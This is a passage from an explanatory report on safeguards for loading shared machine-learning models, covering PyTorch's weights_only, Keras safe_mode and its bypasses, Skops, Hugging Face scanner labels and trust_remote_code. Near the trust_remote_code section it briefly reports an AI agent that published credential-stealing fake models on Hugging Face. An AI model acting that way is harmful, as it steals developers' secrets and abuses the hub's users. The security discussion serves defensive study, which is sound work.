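*Fix* (gimdonghui, 2025) sets weights_only=False inside a function that other parts of Coqui TTS, another speech library, use to open files. If another part of the program passes weights_only=True to that function, Python receives two values for the same setting and raises an error, so the function works only with the unsafe setting.

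These contributors knew that they were restoring the old behaviour, and vviitani-amd described the default correctly. Apart from the text ahmetozer27 pasted, none of them discussed where users' files come from. Their choice is harder to defend when the same function will open a file from anyone than when it loads only official models, because someone who runs Meta's code already trusts Meta.

Ultralytics, which makes the widely used YOLO models for detecting objects in images, had a function that set weights_only to False whenever the caller gave no value. A copy of the code uploaded by sunsmarterjieleaf says its purpose is "to avoid deprecation warnings". The function would have silenced the warnings from PyTorch 2.4 and 2.5, but it also prevented the new default from taking effect. In version 8.3.162, Ultralytics went further and replaced its torch.load calls with a function of this kind.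 In June 2026 it added a safe mode that rebuilds only known model types, but users have to turn it on, and those who don't know about the problem are unlikely to look for the setting.

Other projects kept the restriction. A pull request by the developer shavit, *Load weights only in torch.load*, adopted the safe setting in a version of Coqui TTS, the same library that gimdonghui later patched to remove it. Two speech applications had the same failure with a model that detects who is speaking. According to whisper-smith's *Troubleshooting* page, the program approves the few types this model needs before loading it, and OmniVoice Studio fixed the error in the same way. Users of these applications don't have to judge any NumPy functions themselves, because someone who knew the model had already listed what to approve. The maintainers of ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for running models,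 also set `weights_only` to True in some of their loading code in 2026, in *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints*.

These examples show that both responses were feasible, often for similar software. They aren't evidence of which response was more common, because developers whose files loaded normally had no reason to post anything.

Two projects meant to use the restricted loader but made mistakes. One was Stanza, which tried each file with weights_only=True and retried with weights_only=False if the loader refused it, according to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-54499*. An ordinary user would never have noticed the second attempt. But an attacker's file has to contain something the loader refuses, so the fallback would run the files the loader had blocked. Stanza's developers fixed this in version 1.12.2.

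The other mistake was in Hugging Face's Transformers library. One torch.load call was inside a block labelled safe_globals, which approves extra types for the restricted loader. On PyTorch versions before 2.6, that block did nothing, and because the call didn't set weights_only, it used the old default of False. Developers corrected it in January 2026 with *Fix unsafe torch.load() in _load_rng_state allowing arbitrary code execution*, which notes that every other torch.load call in the file already specified True. The word "safe" in the block's label would have given readers little reason to suspect the call.

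### Files a project made itself

Setting weights_only to False can be reasonable when the developer's own program created the file and nobody else could have altered it. The restricted loader then protects against almost nothing, and the error message's condition for using False is plainly met. RS's error came from a temporary file that NeuralProphet's training function had written and then tried to read back. Similarly, championsnet (2025) reported in *convert_zero_checkpoint_to_fp32_state_dict fails* that PyTorch Lightning, a library for organizing training, could no longer convert checkpoints saved during training into an ordinary format.

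A team has less reason to trust its own files when many people can write to the place where they are stored. In the ByteDance attack that mikaylagawarecki cited, the dangerous files were the company's own checkpoints. A developer should probably be more suspicious of checkpoints on a shared training cluster than of a file just saved to a laptop.

PyTorch's documentation blurs the distinction between trusted and untrusted files. For an old file that contains a whole model, PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* states, "we recommend weights_only=False". That is sensible advice for someone opening their own old project. However, the sentence doesn't limit the advice to files from trusted sources, and the warning about code execution comes only later, inside the sample error message. A developer who found the recommendation through a search could easily apply it to a stranger's model.

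Libraries make it difficult to treat trusted and untrusted files differently. `torch.load` has no information about who made the file it receives, and a library's loading function usually has none either. The application developer may know, but isn't asked if the library has already set `weights_only` to `False`.

### How many models the restricted loader refuses

To measure how often developers would run into this problem, Kellas and colleagues surveyed popular Hugging Face repositories ten times over about two years, identifying formats from file extensions. The number of repositories grew from 2,296 to 16,661. In the last survey, 4,553 had models only in pickle format. Kellas and colleagues give the share as 21%, although 4,553 out of 16,661 is 27%. Twenty-nine of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle, as were more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA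 and Intel.

The researchers then took the 1,500 most popular of these pickle-only repositories and traced which functions each file would call, without running the files. This worked for 1,426 repositories. In 219 of those (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that isn't on PyTorch's default list. Those 219 repositories were downloaded 79.6 million times in a month. The percentage may not hold for less popular repositories, and it includes repositories where only one of several files would be blocked.

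Most of these repositories would therefore load with the restriction in place. A library that sets weights_only to False because one model fails removes the protection from every other model its users load, including those that work with the restriction.

The refusals across all 219 repositories involved only 36 different functions, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. Approving functions by name therefore looks more practical for maintainers than RS's experience suggests, though each developer still has to find out which of the 36 their own model needs.

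Kellas and colleagues built a tool, PickleBall, to do that work automatically. It reads the source code of the library that made a model, identifies the functions and classes that a genuine model of that type needs, and blocks everything else when the file loads. If a file refers to anything blocked, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. In tests, PickleBall loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and stopped all 84 malicious ones. The researchers first had to adjust some libraries' source code by hand, and a fifth of the harmless models still failed to load, so developers using PickleBall would sometimes face the same temptation to turn the protection off.

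The main example is Flair, a library for analysing text. One of its models, which finds names of people and places in English, has been downloaded more than a million times. The model's documentation tells developers to load it with a Flair function that sets weights_only to False, because Flair's models need functions that PyTorch doesn't approve. The developer loads the model with one line of code and sees no warning or error from PyTorch, because Flair has chosen the setting explicitly.

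The only visible sign of risk is on Hugging Face, where the scanner marks some of the model's imports as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues checked the file's operations against Flair's source code and concluded it was harmless. An ordinary user would have to repeat that work for every model, or ignore the scanner.

*Flair Vulnerability Report* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes the same problem in another of the library's loading functions. HiddenLayer emailed Flair's maintainers on 11 December 2025 and again on 12 February 2026, got no reply, and published the report on 26 February. *CVE-2026-3071 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists every version from 0.4.1 to the latest as affected.

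Users can override a library's choice by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, which makes every `torch.load` call in a program use `weights_only=True`, even where the code specifies `False`. But a Flair user would first have to know that Flair had turned the protection off, and the override would then stop many of Flair's own models from loading.

### The move to safetensors

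Developers can avoid unsafe loading by using safetensors, a format whose files can't run code. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, examined how older projects had adopted it. From nearly a million Hugging Face repositories, they selected 1,032 that were created before the format's release in September 2022, contained a model file and had last changed in 2024. Of 4,889 changes to model files in these repositories, 418 added a safetensors file.

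For 95.7% of those additions, the maintainers had accepted a pull request from Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool rather than converting the files themselves. The way repositories were selected may have inflated this figure, since accepting a request in 2024 would itself have made an old repository count as recently changed. After conversion, 98.7% of the repositories kept their old PyTorch files, so a program that requested the old file by name would still load a pickle file.

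Most maintainers never accepted the tool's requests. Casey and colleagues collected 43,596 of them and found that 83.5% were still open and only 13.9% had been merged. The merged share rose from 12.7% for 2023 to 30.6% for 2024. Of the requests made by Hugging Face staff, 93% were merged. The researchers suggest that other developers either don't trust the tool or don't want to use it. For many repositories, neglect seems at least as likely an explanation, because anyone can request a conversion of any public model, including one whose owner stopped looking at it years ago.

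Only 27 of the requests had two or more comments from people. In these, developers mostly wanted to know whether the converted model would behave like the original, and some reported corrupted files or worse results. One maintainer questioned the point of the format. A Hugging Face developer replied by describing what an attacker could do with a pickle file, while another commenter said the main benefit was faster loading.

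Casey and colleagues also sorted 418 discussions from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face by topic. Some people compared the security of safetensors and pickle, but many questions were about how to load a file, convert it or fix an error. That fits the comment about speed. A developer who uses safetensors because it loads faster can be protected from malicious pickle files without ever learning about the danger, and may see little reason to hesitate when another model is available only as pickle.

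The conversion tool had to open a pickle file with torch.load before converting it. HiddenLayer showed in February 2024 that an attacker could use this step to take over the conversion service.

### The flaw in the restricted loader

INCIBE's vulnerability record *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) disclosed on 18 April 2025 that a malicious file could run commands even with weights_only set to True. The flaw affected versions 2.5.1 and earlier and scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. PyTorch had fixed it in version 2.6.0, the same release that changed the default.

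The disclosure undercut advice that PyTorch had been giving for months. A warning in versions 2.4 and 2.5 advised developers to set weights_only to True for files they didn't fully control. Anyone who did so but didn't upgrade later was relying on a setting that an attacker could defeat. The person who reported the flaw wrote in OSV's *PyTorch* advisory that PyTorch's documentation called the setting safe, so people who knew that False was dangerous would naturally choose True. True was still the better choice, because an attacker could exploit False without needing a flaw.

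The same advice had spread to other tools. Bandit, a program that checks Python code for security problems, flags risky torch.load calls. Its *B614* page lists "two safe alternatives", weights_only=True and safetensors, but doesn't mention a PyTorch version when describing weights_only=True. A developer running PyTorch 2.5 could have followed this advice and passed Bandit's check while remaining exposed.

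The correct advice after April 2025 was to upgrade. Ultralytics' *Community Notice* told users to do so and to load weights only from official and trusted sources. For some projects, the upgrade that fixed the flaw also stopped their models from loading, so staying on an older version to avoid the error meant keeping the vulnerability.

In *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a developer who couldn't upgrade from that version asked for help after trying to copy ten separate changes into the old code. The reply was that the flaw "only matters if you load untrusted model from the wild", which people generally shouldn't do. This is sound security advice, but it leaves the role of weights_only unclear. Developers who load only trusted files hardly need the setting, and the warning in versions 2.4 and 2.5 had recommended it for the untrusted files that the reply advised against loading.

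OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes a second, later flaw in which a malicious file can corrupt memory when the restricted loader opens it, which could let an attacker run code. The flaw affected all PyTorch versions before 2.10.0, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026).

By then PyTorch had started to describe the setting more cautiously. On 27 October 2025, nine months after making weights_only=True the default, it added a list of the setting's limits to its documentation. The setting doesn't stop a file from crashing or overloading a program, and memory corruption "might still be possible". The *torch.load* page for version 2.14 opens with the warning "Never load data from an untrusted source", which applies whichever setting the developer uses. The name weights_only doesn't indicate these limits, so a developer who sees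 it in code could reasonably assume that a file loaded this way can do no harm.

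## Keras safe mode and the labels developers trust

PyTorch's weights_only setting is named for what a file may contain, while its nearest equivalent in the neural network library Keras, safe_mode, is named for a result. Because safe_mode is on by default and visible in loading code, developers often notice it, but many overestimate the protection it provides.

### What safe mode restricts

Keras saves a model as a .keras file, a zip archive that holds the weights, some information needed to resume training, and a JSON description of the model's layers. The code for most layers comes with Keras, so the file only has to name them. A Lambda layer is an exception. Developers use it to add their own Python function to a model, for instance to rescale the pixel values in an image, and Keras can store that function's compiled code in the file. A Lambda layer in a stranger's file could therefore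 contain any program.

Since version 2.13, released in 2023, Keras has by default raised an error when a developer tries to load a .keras file containing code of this kind. The developer has to set safe_mode to False to load the file.

Keras' documentation page *Whole model saving & loading* briefly describes safe mode, which controls "whether to disallow unsafe lambda deserialization". When safe mode is off, loading "has the potential to trigger arbitrary code execution". The setting is "only applicable to the Keras v3 model format".

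Read strictly, this is a promise to block only one kind of layer in one kind of file. But the warning about turning safe mode off can lead readers to think that loading can't run code while safe mode is on, a guarantee that appears nowhere in the documentation. Even specialists read it that way. *AuraForge* (2026), a paper on training coding agents to write secure software, describes safe mode's promise as "loading a model file never executes code from the file".

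The limit on formats is also easy to misread. "Keras v3 model format" means the .keras file, which later releases of Keras 2 could already load, but someone running Keras 3 could take the phrase to mean any model that Keras 3 opens.

### The setting that older files ignored

Keras used to save whole models in HDF5, a general format for scientific data, and many people still have these files, which usually end in .h5. The same function loads both HDF5 files and the newer .keras format. Until version 3.11.3, it passed HDF5 files to an older routine without the `safe_mode` setting, and that routine did not restrict Lambda layers. Setting `safe_mode=True` therefore gave developers no protection when they loaded an .h5 file.

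According to Digregorio and colleagues, Keras 3 warned that the format was legacy but gave no warning or error about safe mode. OSV's security advisory *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) lists every version from 3.0.0 to 3.11.2 as affected.

In April 2024 the CERT Coordination Center, which helps coordinate the disclosure of software flaws, published a note, *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024), explaining that Keras didn't perform the check on older formats. But the note's main advice was to upgrade to 2.13 or later and make sure that safe_mode wasn't False. The advice to use the newer file format came further down. A developer who followed only the main advice and kept loading .h5 files was no better protected against a malicious Lambda layer than before.

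The person who reported the problem to Keras had asked several colleagues, all cybersecurity researchers, what they would expect when loading an .h5 file with safe mode on. According to OSV, none of them expected Keras to ignore the setting silently, even after reading the documentation. This was an informal test on a handful of people, but the documentation's sentence about formats did not help even these specialists. That sentence limits the setting to certain formats without explaining what happens with others, so a reader could reasonably expect an error message.

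Safe mode also had vulnerabilities in the format it was designed for. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras checked the references in a .keras file's layer descriptions too loosely, so a file could make Keras call functions unrelated to neural networks. Keras 3.9 limited files to a list of trusted modules, mostly its own. The researchers then showed that an attacker could misuse Keras's own functions, for example to turn off safe mode during loading. Neither attack needed code stored in the file, which safe mode was built to block.

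### What developers thought the setting did

Digregorio and colleagues used the survey described earlier to find out how developers read such settings. They analysed answers only from the 53 of its 62 respondents who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 33 named machine learning or AI as their main field, nine named cybersecurity, and 11 named other areas such as data science and robotics. The 53 respondents rated their machine learning expertise at 3.47 out of 5 on average.

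Each participant saw four short scripts that load a shared model. Two used Keras and differed only in whether safe_mode was False or True. The other two used PyTorch, one with weights_only set to False and one with it set to True. Participants rated their comfort with each script from 1 to 10. They explained any discomfort in their own words or by choosing from a list that included ethical concerns, biased data and cybersecurity risks.

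| Setting | Mean comfort (out of 10) | Worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| safe_mode=False | 4.5 | 44 of 53 (83%) |
| safe_mode=True | 7.8 | 8 of 53 (15.1%) |
| weights_only=False | 5.9 | 28 of 53 (52.8%) |
| weights_only=True | 7.0 | 13 of 53 (24.5%) |

With safe mode off, the comfort ratings varied widely. With it on, they clustered near the top of the scale.

The researchers tested both shifts with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each person's two ratings and so accounts for some people being more trusting than others. For safe_mode the p-value was 3.14 × 10⁻⁹, so a difference this large would almost never appear if the setting had no effect on comfort. The effect size was 0.87, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. For weights_only the p-value was 0.0054 and the effect size was 0.42, a more moderate shift.

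Participants had good reason to feel more comfortable with safe mode on, since it blocks a simple and well-known attack. But the number who still worried about code execution looks too low. The eight who did were four of the nine cybersecurity specialists and four of the other 44 participants (9%).

The 15.1% may well understate how many participants knew that safe mode could fail, because nobody asked them directly whether the file could run code. They gave reasons for discomfort, and those who felt fairly comfortable had little reason to name a remaining risk. Another limitation is that participants saw both versions of the script, which draws attention to the one word that changed.

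The survey can't establish that the name "safe_mode" misleads people more than "weights_only" does. For the script with `weights_only=True`, the researchers told participants that they would have to supply the model's definition separately, possibly by importing shared code. Importing shared code is a real risk, and mentioning it may have lowered the ratings. Digregorio and colleagues suggest both this explanation and the difference in names. Separating the two would require an experiment that changes only the name.

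The scripts with protection turned off make a better comparison, because that extra instruction didn't apply to them. Both settings let a malicious file run any code, but 44 people worried about this when they saw `safe_mode=False` and only 28 when they saw `weights_only=False`. The libraries differ in other ways, so the name may not explain all of the gap. Still, the name "safe_mode" seems to work quite well as a warning to people who are about to turn the protection off, though it gives everybody else too much confidence.

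The sample was small and informally recruited, so the percentages aren't reliable estimates for all machine learning developers. People who answer a survey about loading models probably know more about the subject than the average developer, so the wider population may be even less aware of what safe mode doesn't cover.

Unlike users of Flair, which switched off PyTorch's protection where they couldn't see it, the survey participants could see the safe mode setting, and most understood which value was more protective. In terms of the three tests of legibility, they could find the safeguard but misjudged what it covered. They needed a description of what could still go wrong with safe mode on. Making the setting more prominent would not help them and might make things worse.

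### Google and the Keras team disagree

Digregorio and colleagues first reported the HDF5 problem to Google's open-source security team, which handles reports for projects connected with Google. The team closed the report as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". In correspondence the researchers quote, the team said it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", meaning a barrier people can rely on to keep an attacker out. It added, "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name) for that level of protection." The team had changed its mind after the researchers misused Keras's own functions to get past the earlier fix.

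It reasoned that a truly safe mode "isn't really possible" in Python for this purpose, because a model is code and loading a stranger's model is like running a stranger's program. Google had taken a similar position in 2024. According to the CERT Coordination Center, Google considered the Lambda layer problem "sufficiently covered in documentation", in TensorFlow's security policy, and therefore not a vulnerability. CERT published anyway to give users a reason to upgrade. It doubted that all the newcomers building on shared models understood the policy. Many might assume that a trusted library would run only its own code.

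Google's security team added that it didn't speak for the Keras team, which might see things differently. When the researchers contacted the Keras team through a private advisory on GitHub, it did see things differently and accepted the concern. From version 3.11.3, the loading function passes safe_mode to the older routine, which now restricts Lambda layers in the same way. Google, in its separate role as an issuer of vulnerability numbers, assigned the flaw CVE-2025-9905.

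The reporter originally proposed that Keras raise an error whenever someone loaded an HDF5 file with safe mode on, explaining that the setting didn't work for that format. This would have taught developers about the limit. But safe mode is on by default, so the error would have stopped every ordinary .h5 file from loading. The quickest workaround would have been to set `safe_mode=False`, and PyTorch's experience suggests that many people would have done so. The Keras team's fix was probably the better choice because it stops only files with something suspicious in them and works for developers who never read an error message or an advisory.

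Events since then favour Google's position on whether anyone should rely on safe mode. OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), published in April, describes a flaw in Keras 3.13.0 that let a .keras file bring in a second model in another format. That model could run an attacker's code when the developer used it, even with safe mode on. In July, Red Hat's *Bug 2496942 (CVE-2026-12481)* (2026) recorded another flaw in version 3.14.0. If a program rebuilt a Lambda layer outside the normal loading process and left safe mode unset, Keras didn't apply the block.

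The check can still be worth fixing, even if nobody should rely on it to protect a server full of customer data. The two positions lead to different advice only when a developer has a file from a stranger. Google's view is that the developer should open it in an isolated environment, with nothing valuable within reach, whatever the safe mode setting. Keras's own security policy has supported this view since February 2024, when *Security Awareness for users on Security Policy* (Joyce, 2024), a contributor's change, added a passage warning that people who share models are in effect running one another's code, and that "there are no reliable methods available to detect malicious models". But that passage is about servers shared by several customers, and a developer looking up how to load a file has no particular reason to read it.

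Security fixes also protect only the users who install them. Digregorio and colleagues counted Keras downloads in the three weeks after version 3.9.0 came out with security fixes in March 2025. That version had the most downloads, followed by two versions from 2023, 2.15.0 with 1.1 million and 2.13.1 with 900,000. Automated systems account for many downloads of this kind, so the figures don't show how many people use each version, and the researchers present them only as a hint of how slowly users upgrade.

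In late 2026 the Keras documentation still described safe_mode as applying only to the v3 format, more than a year after the team extended it to HDF5, and TensorFlow's *load model* repeats the sentence. The documentation therefore understates which formats the setting protects. It also doesn't mention the bypasses, the advice to isolate untrusted models, or the view of Google's security team that the setting isn't reliable enough to depend on, so a developer who looks it up will learn about as much as the survey participants could guess from its name.

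### Skops and the careful reviewer

Skops, a library that Hugging Face introduced in 2022, takes a different approach to the same problem. It saves models made with scikit-learn, the main Python library for traditional machine learning, without using pickle. Skops has a built-in list of trusted types. Before loading a file, the developer uses Skops to find any types in the file that are not on the list, reviews them, and approves each one by name. Loading fails if any of them is not approved.

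This safeguard depends on a person's review, and the maintainers have tried to make that person pay attention. Developers could once skip the review by setting `trusted=True`. According to its changelog, Skops removed that option in version 0.10 "to further encourage users to inspect the input data before loading it". Skops can also draw a diagram of a file's structure, but its documentation warns developers not to approve everything in the diagram just because it looks innocent.

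However, Digregorio and colleagues found two flaws in which the name that Skops checked and showed to the developer did not match what it then ran. A developer who fully understood the procedure and read the list carefully could still approve an entry that looked harmless and so let the file do something else. Skops fixed both flaws in version 0.12.0.

The third flaw resembled Stanza's fallback. Skops has a feature that loads a model to generate its model card. If the file wasn't in the Skops format, the feature silently switched to a pickle-based loader, without any of the usual checks. The feature identified the format from the file's contents, so even a file ending in .skops could trigger the switch. Since version 0.13.0, developers have had to allow pickle explicitly.

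The page that explains this is still titled "Secure persistence with skops", but its opening note has changed. In an earlier version, Skops warned that the feature was under heavy development and that "there might be security issues at the moment", which suggests that the problem was temporary. Skops now tells people to load files only from sources they trust, "as with any deserialization format". This is more accurate, but it is an odd fit with the title.

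### "Safe" labels on Hugging Face

Hubs give developers another label to rely on. Digregorio and colleagues asked the 53 participants whether loading a model from a hub with built-in security scanners, such as Hugging Face, would change how comfortable they felt, and 39 (73.6%) said they would feel more comfortable. The question was hypothetical and mentioned the scanners, so the result may overstate how much people think about them in practice.

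Hugging Face ran four scanners on uploaded models at the time: its own pickle scanner, the general antivirus program ClamAV, and tools from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. The label users saw was the most severe of the four results. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded working attacks for the flaws they had found, with Hugging Face's permission and several weeks after the flaws became public. They also uploaded some ordinary Keras files for comparison.

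| Uploaded file | Protect AI | JFrog | Label shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skops attacks (two files) | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| .keras file, malicious Lambda layer | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| .keras file, harmless Lambda layer | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| .keras file, no Lambda layer | No issue | No issue | Safe |

ClamAV reported no issue with any of these files, and the pickle scanner classified them all as "not a pickle". None of the four scanners that examined the two Skops attacks supported the Skops format, yet Hugging Face combined their results into "Safe". The harmless Keras file in the bottom row got the same label after being examined by scanners that did support its format, so developers could not use the label to tell these cases apart. This is particularly awkward because Hugging Face had itself promoted Skops as a secure format.

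The labels also wrongly flagged harmless files. A file whose Lambda layer did nothing got the same "Unsafe" label as one whose Lambda layer opened a command line for an attacker. Developers who use Lambda layers for ordinary purposes will soon learn to ignore that warning.

Hugging Face has since added another scanner. VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for malware, announced in October that its results would appear on the hub's file pages. It said it was adding tools for model formats, but named none for Skops. JFrog's product documentation, *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, lists nine file types that its Xray scanner covers. Skops is not among them, although the version of the scanner on Hugging Face may differ. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page about JFrog doesn't list formats.

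Hugging Face's documentation also doesn't describe a label for files that its scanners can't read. According to *Malware Scanning*, a file without a badge is waiting to be scanned, is being scanned, or has hit an error. It seems likely that an unsupported file could still be labeled "Safe", but only repeating the upload test would settle it.

A label for "no verdict" would matter for common formats too. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-source scanners on artificial pickle and PyTorch files, grouped into families of near-identical copies. ModelScan's verdicts were all correct, but it reached one for only 67 of the 135 families that the researchers had labelled as malicious or harmless. ModelAudit gave a verdict on all 135 and caught every malicious family, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. These were not Hugging Face's scanners or labels,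 but a hub that relied on ModelScan alone and displayed scans without a verdict as "Safe" would have given that label to 48 of the 70 malicious families.

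## The trust_remote_code setting in Hugging Face Transformers

Scanners such as ModelScan look for dangerous content in saved model files. A Hugging Face repository can also contain ordinary Python programs, and Transformers will run them if the developer sets trust_remote_code to True. The setting is off by default, and its name describes the risk far more clearly than safe_mode does. Still, some developers misread it, and others paste it from an example without thinking. A few libraries have also run the code for developers who left the setting off.

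### Why some models need their own code

A model's weights are only numbers, so a program also needs code that specifies which calculations to do with them and in what order. Transformers includes that code for well-known designs, so many repositories need only the weights and a configuration file with details such as the number of layers. Hugging Face's *Loading models* uses the term "custom model" for a model whose code isn't part of Transformers.

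Researchers who invent a new way of representing word order, for example, have to publish their code with the weights, or every user would have to implement the design themselves. Library maintainers sometimes add the code to Transformers later, and users can then load that model without the setting.

Siddiq and colleagues counted repositories with custom code on five hubs.

| Hub | With custom code | All repositories | Share |
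|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 2,107,935 | 1.7% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 192,556 | 3.2% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 68,736 | 4.6% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% |

The total is about 46,000, though the researchers describe it as around 45,000. The number of models that can't load without their own code is probably lower, because the count includes any repository with a file called `__init__.py` or `tokenizer.py`, and some of those files may be unrelated to loading.

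PyTorch Hub has a similar setting, trust_repo, which controls whether the developer sees a prompt before running a repository's code. Every model on the hub depends on code from its repository, so a developer can't avoid the decision by choosing a different model there.

### What happens when the setting is on

Suppose the shop's developer replaces Gemma 4 with a custom model and sets trust_remote_code to True. Transformers first reads the repository's configuration file, where an entry called auto_map identifies the Python file with the code for each part of the model. Transformers copies those files to a folder on the developer's machine and imports them, which runs their code. The library then builds the model and loads the weights.

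The imported code has the same access as the developer's own program, so it can read files and passwords and send them over the internet. Safetensors doesn't prevent this, because it only makes the weights safe to load. None of the five hubs provides a sandbox, an isolated environment that would limit what the code could reach.

In November 2026, JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models that stole credentials, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). With trust_remote_code on, the malicious code would run before Transformers read any weights. One of the models had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no evidence of real victims.

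If the developer doesn't set `trust_remote_code`, Transformers can show a prompt. A user pasted one into the forum thread *When I load model*. It has a notice that the repository "contains custom code which must be executed to correctly load the model", a link to the files, and the closing question "Do you wish to run the custom code? [y/N]". The capital N conventionally means that pressing Enter counts as "no".

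This is a fairly good warning because it appears when the developer has to decide and links to the code in question. But according to its text, passing `trust_remote_code=True` will prevent future prompts. A developer who does this because they trust one version of a repository also allows whatever code it contains later.

### What pinning a revision adds

Hugging Face gives every saved change to a repository an identifier called a commit hash. A developer normally gets the latest version of a model, but can pin it to a specific version by passing that version's hash as the `revision`. Hugging Face recommends pinning custom models as "an extra layer of security".

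Pinning protects against later changes. If an attacker takes over the model author's account, a program pinned to an older hash won't load the attacker's new code. But pinning doesn't help if the code was already malicious when the developer chose that version, so developers gain much more from pinning code that someone has reviewed.

The developer also has to pin a commit hash, because `main` refers to the repository's current version and the repository's owner can move a tag such as `v1.0` to different files. Bandit's *B615* page lists both among its examples of unsafe downloads. An `auto_map` entry can also point to a second repository, and a hash for the first repository doesn't fix the version of the second.

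In August 2026, hironakamura_ai's *LLM-jp-4のtrust_remote_codeを固定して監査する* ("Pinning and auditing trust_remote_code for LLM-jp-4") advised developers to pin the code that the setting would load, and only then download the weights. That order makes sense because somebody who has just spent hours downloading a large model has a strong incentive to approve whatever code it needs to run.

### How the 2026 study collected developers' posts

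Siddiq and colleagues also studied how developers discuss these settings. Besides the GitHub issues described earlier, they searched GitHub's pull requests and discussions, Hugging Face, Stack Overflow and PyTorch's forums. The search returned thousands of pull requests, 418 Hugging Face posts, 354 GitHub discussions and 289 Stack Overflow posts.

The researchers filtered the issues and pull requests by title and discarded posts that only mentioned a setting in pasted code. This left 612 items: 297 pull requests, 222 GitHub issues, 39 Hugging Face threads, 27 GitHub discussions and 27 Stack Overflow posts. None of the 23 discussions from PyTorch's forums was relevant.

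The researchers used open coding, developing their labels as they read instead of starting with a fixed list. They discussed disagreements in weekly meetings, and a senior researcher settled those that remained. The moderate agreement mentioned earlier (a kappa of 0.50) was about which posts were relevant, so another team might well have kept a different set. The study gives no separate figure for agreement on the labels.

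The researchers grouped developers' concerns into six categories.

| Category | Typical subjects |
|---|---|
| Compatibility and integration | Loading failures, hosting restrictions, conflicting versions |
| Avoiding remote code | Workarounds, competition rules, reluctance to run strangers' code |
| Official support | Requests to add a model's code to the main library |
| Misconceptions and confusion | Wrong beliefs about what the setting does |
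| Security and trust | Malicious code, uncertainty about what trusting a model involves |
| Usability and documentation | Unclear errors, missing examples, where to put the setting |

Only the misconceptions category directly concerns false beliefs, although the last two categories also include people who knew they didn't understand something. Nearly half the sample is pull requests, so it probably overrepresents people who maintain software.

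### What developers misunderstood

Siddiq and colleagues report that many users thought the setting only let Transformers read metadata describing a model. A user who believed this could turn it on without considering that they were about to run a stranger's code.

Developers can also underestimate the setting's risks after asking about it. In *How to use this without trust_code=True?*, ambrosemcduffy wanted to run a Jina AI model on sensitive company data without turning the setting on. A respondent said that trust_remote_code "does not result in your sensitive data being disclosed" and was necessary only because the model's code wasn't yet part of Transformers. ambrosemcduffy accepted this and thanked the respondent.

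The reply was only partly right. Turning on the setting doesn't send data anywhere, but the code it allows to run could. Jina AI's code may have been safe, but ambrosemcduffy needed to know that the answer depended on the code and on whether anyone had checked it.

Setting `trust_remote_code=True` and pinning a revision are independent, but some other developers thought that pinning a revision also gave permission to run a model's custom code, or that giving permission also pinned a revision. Hugging Face's example may add to the confusion because it does both in the same call without explaining that they are independent.

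Version settings can confuse developers even when trust is not at issue. In the 2026 thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, a developer who had read the library's source code still couldn't see why it needed a commit hash as well as a revision. The hash seemed to affect only files already on the machine, while new downloads relied on the revision. Developers need to know what each setting does when they pin code for security.

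A third group expected trust_remote_code to work the same way in every library and with every model. In 2024, Narsil's *Pickle conversion now requires `--trust-remote-code`* extended the flag to converting pickle files in one of Hugging Face's serving tools. Someone who had learned that the flag applied to a repository's Python files could easily be puzzled to need it for a model without any.

Transformers has handled `trust_remote_code` inconsistently. A change by ydshieh, *Accept `trust_remote_code` and ignore it in `PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained`*, made one of the library's loading classes accept the setting but ignore it. This was probably harmless, since a developer who names a built-in model class has already chosen the library's own code. But a developer testing the setting there would see no difference between True and False, and could wrongly conclude that it has little effect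 anywhere.

### Developers who refused

Many developers understood the risk well enough to look for alternatives. Siddiq and colleagues found people who copied repositories, edited model files by hand, or modified the library to avoid turning on `trust_remote_code`. Some were following security policies and others were entering competitions that prohibited remote code, so avoiding the setting doesn't always show that a developer understood the danger.

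These workarounds are safer only if somebody reads the code. A developer who copies a stranger's Python file into a project and imports it still runs the stranger's code, but without seeing the prompt. The copy won't change unexpectedly, but pinning offers the same benefit. The copy also takes more work to maintain, and the developer may miss later fixes.

Hosting companies can decide for their customers whether to trust remote code. Exoscale's *Trusted model providers* explains that the company allows remote code only from a predefined list of providers. Customers lose access to some models but don't have to judge each repository themselves.

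In *Security considerations for trust_remote_code=True*, a developer asked the Diffusers team about Diffusers' trust_remote_code setting and compared it to passing unchecked code from the internet to exec(), a Python function that runs text as a program. Giving a personal opinion, asomoza questioned why anyone would call it "soft" consent when the developer had to add an explicit argument, and said that nobody should put copied code into production without fully understanding it.

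The developer agreed that the argument was explicit but still considered it "a soft form of consent", because wrapper libraries could hide it and people could copy it without realizing what it did. This seems right, since typing the argument may be good evidence that the person who first wrote the line consented, but it is weak evidence that later users of the line did.

### Copied examples and unreliable wrappers

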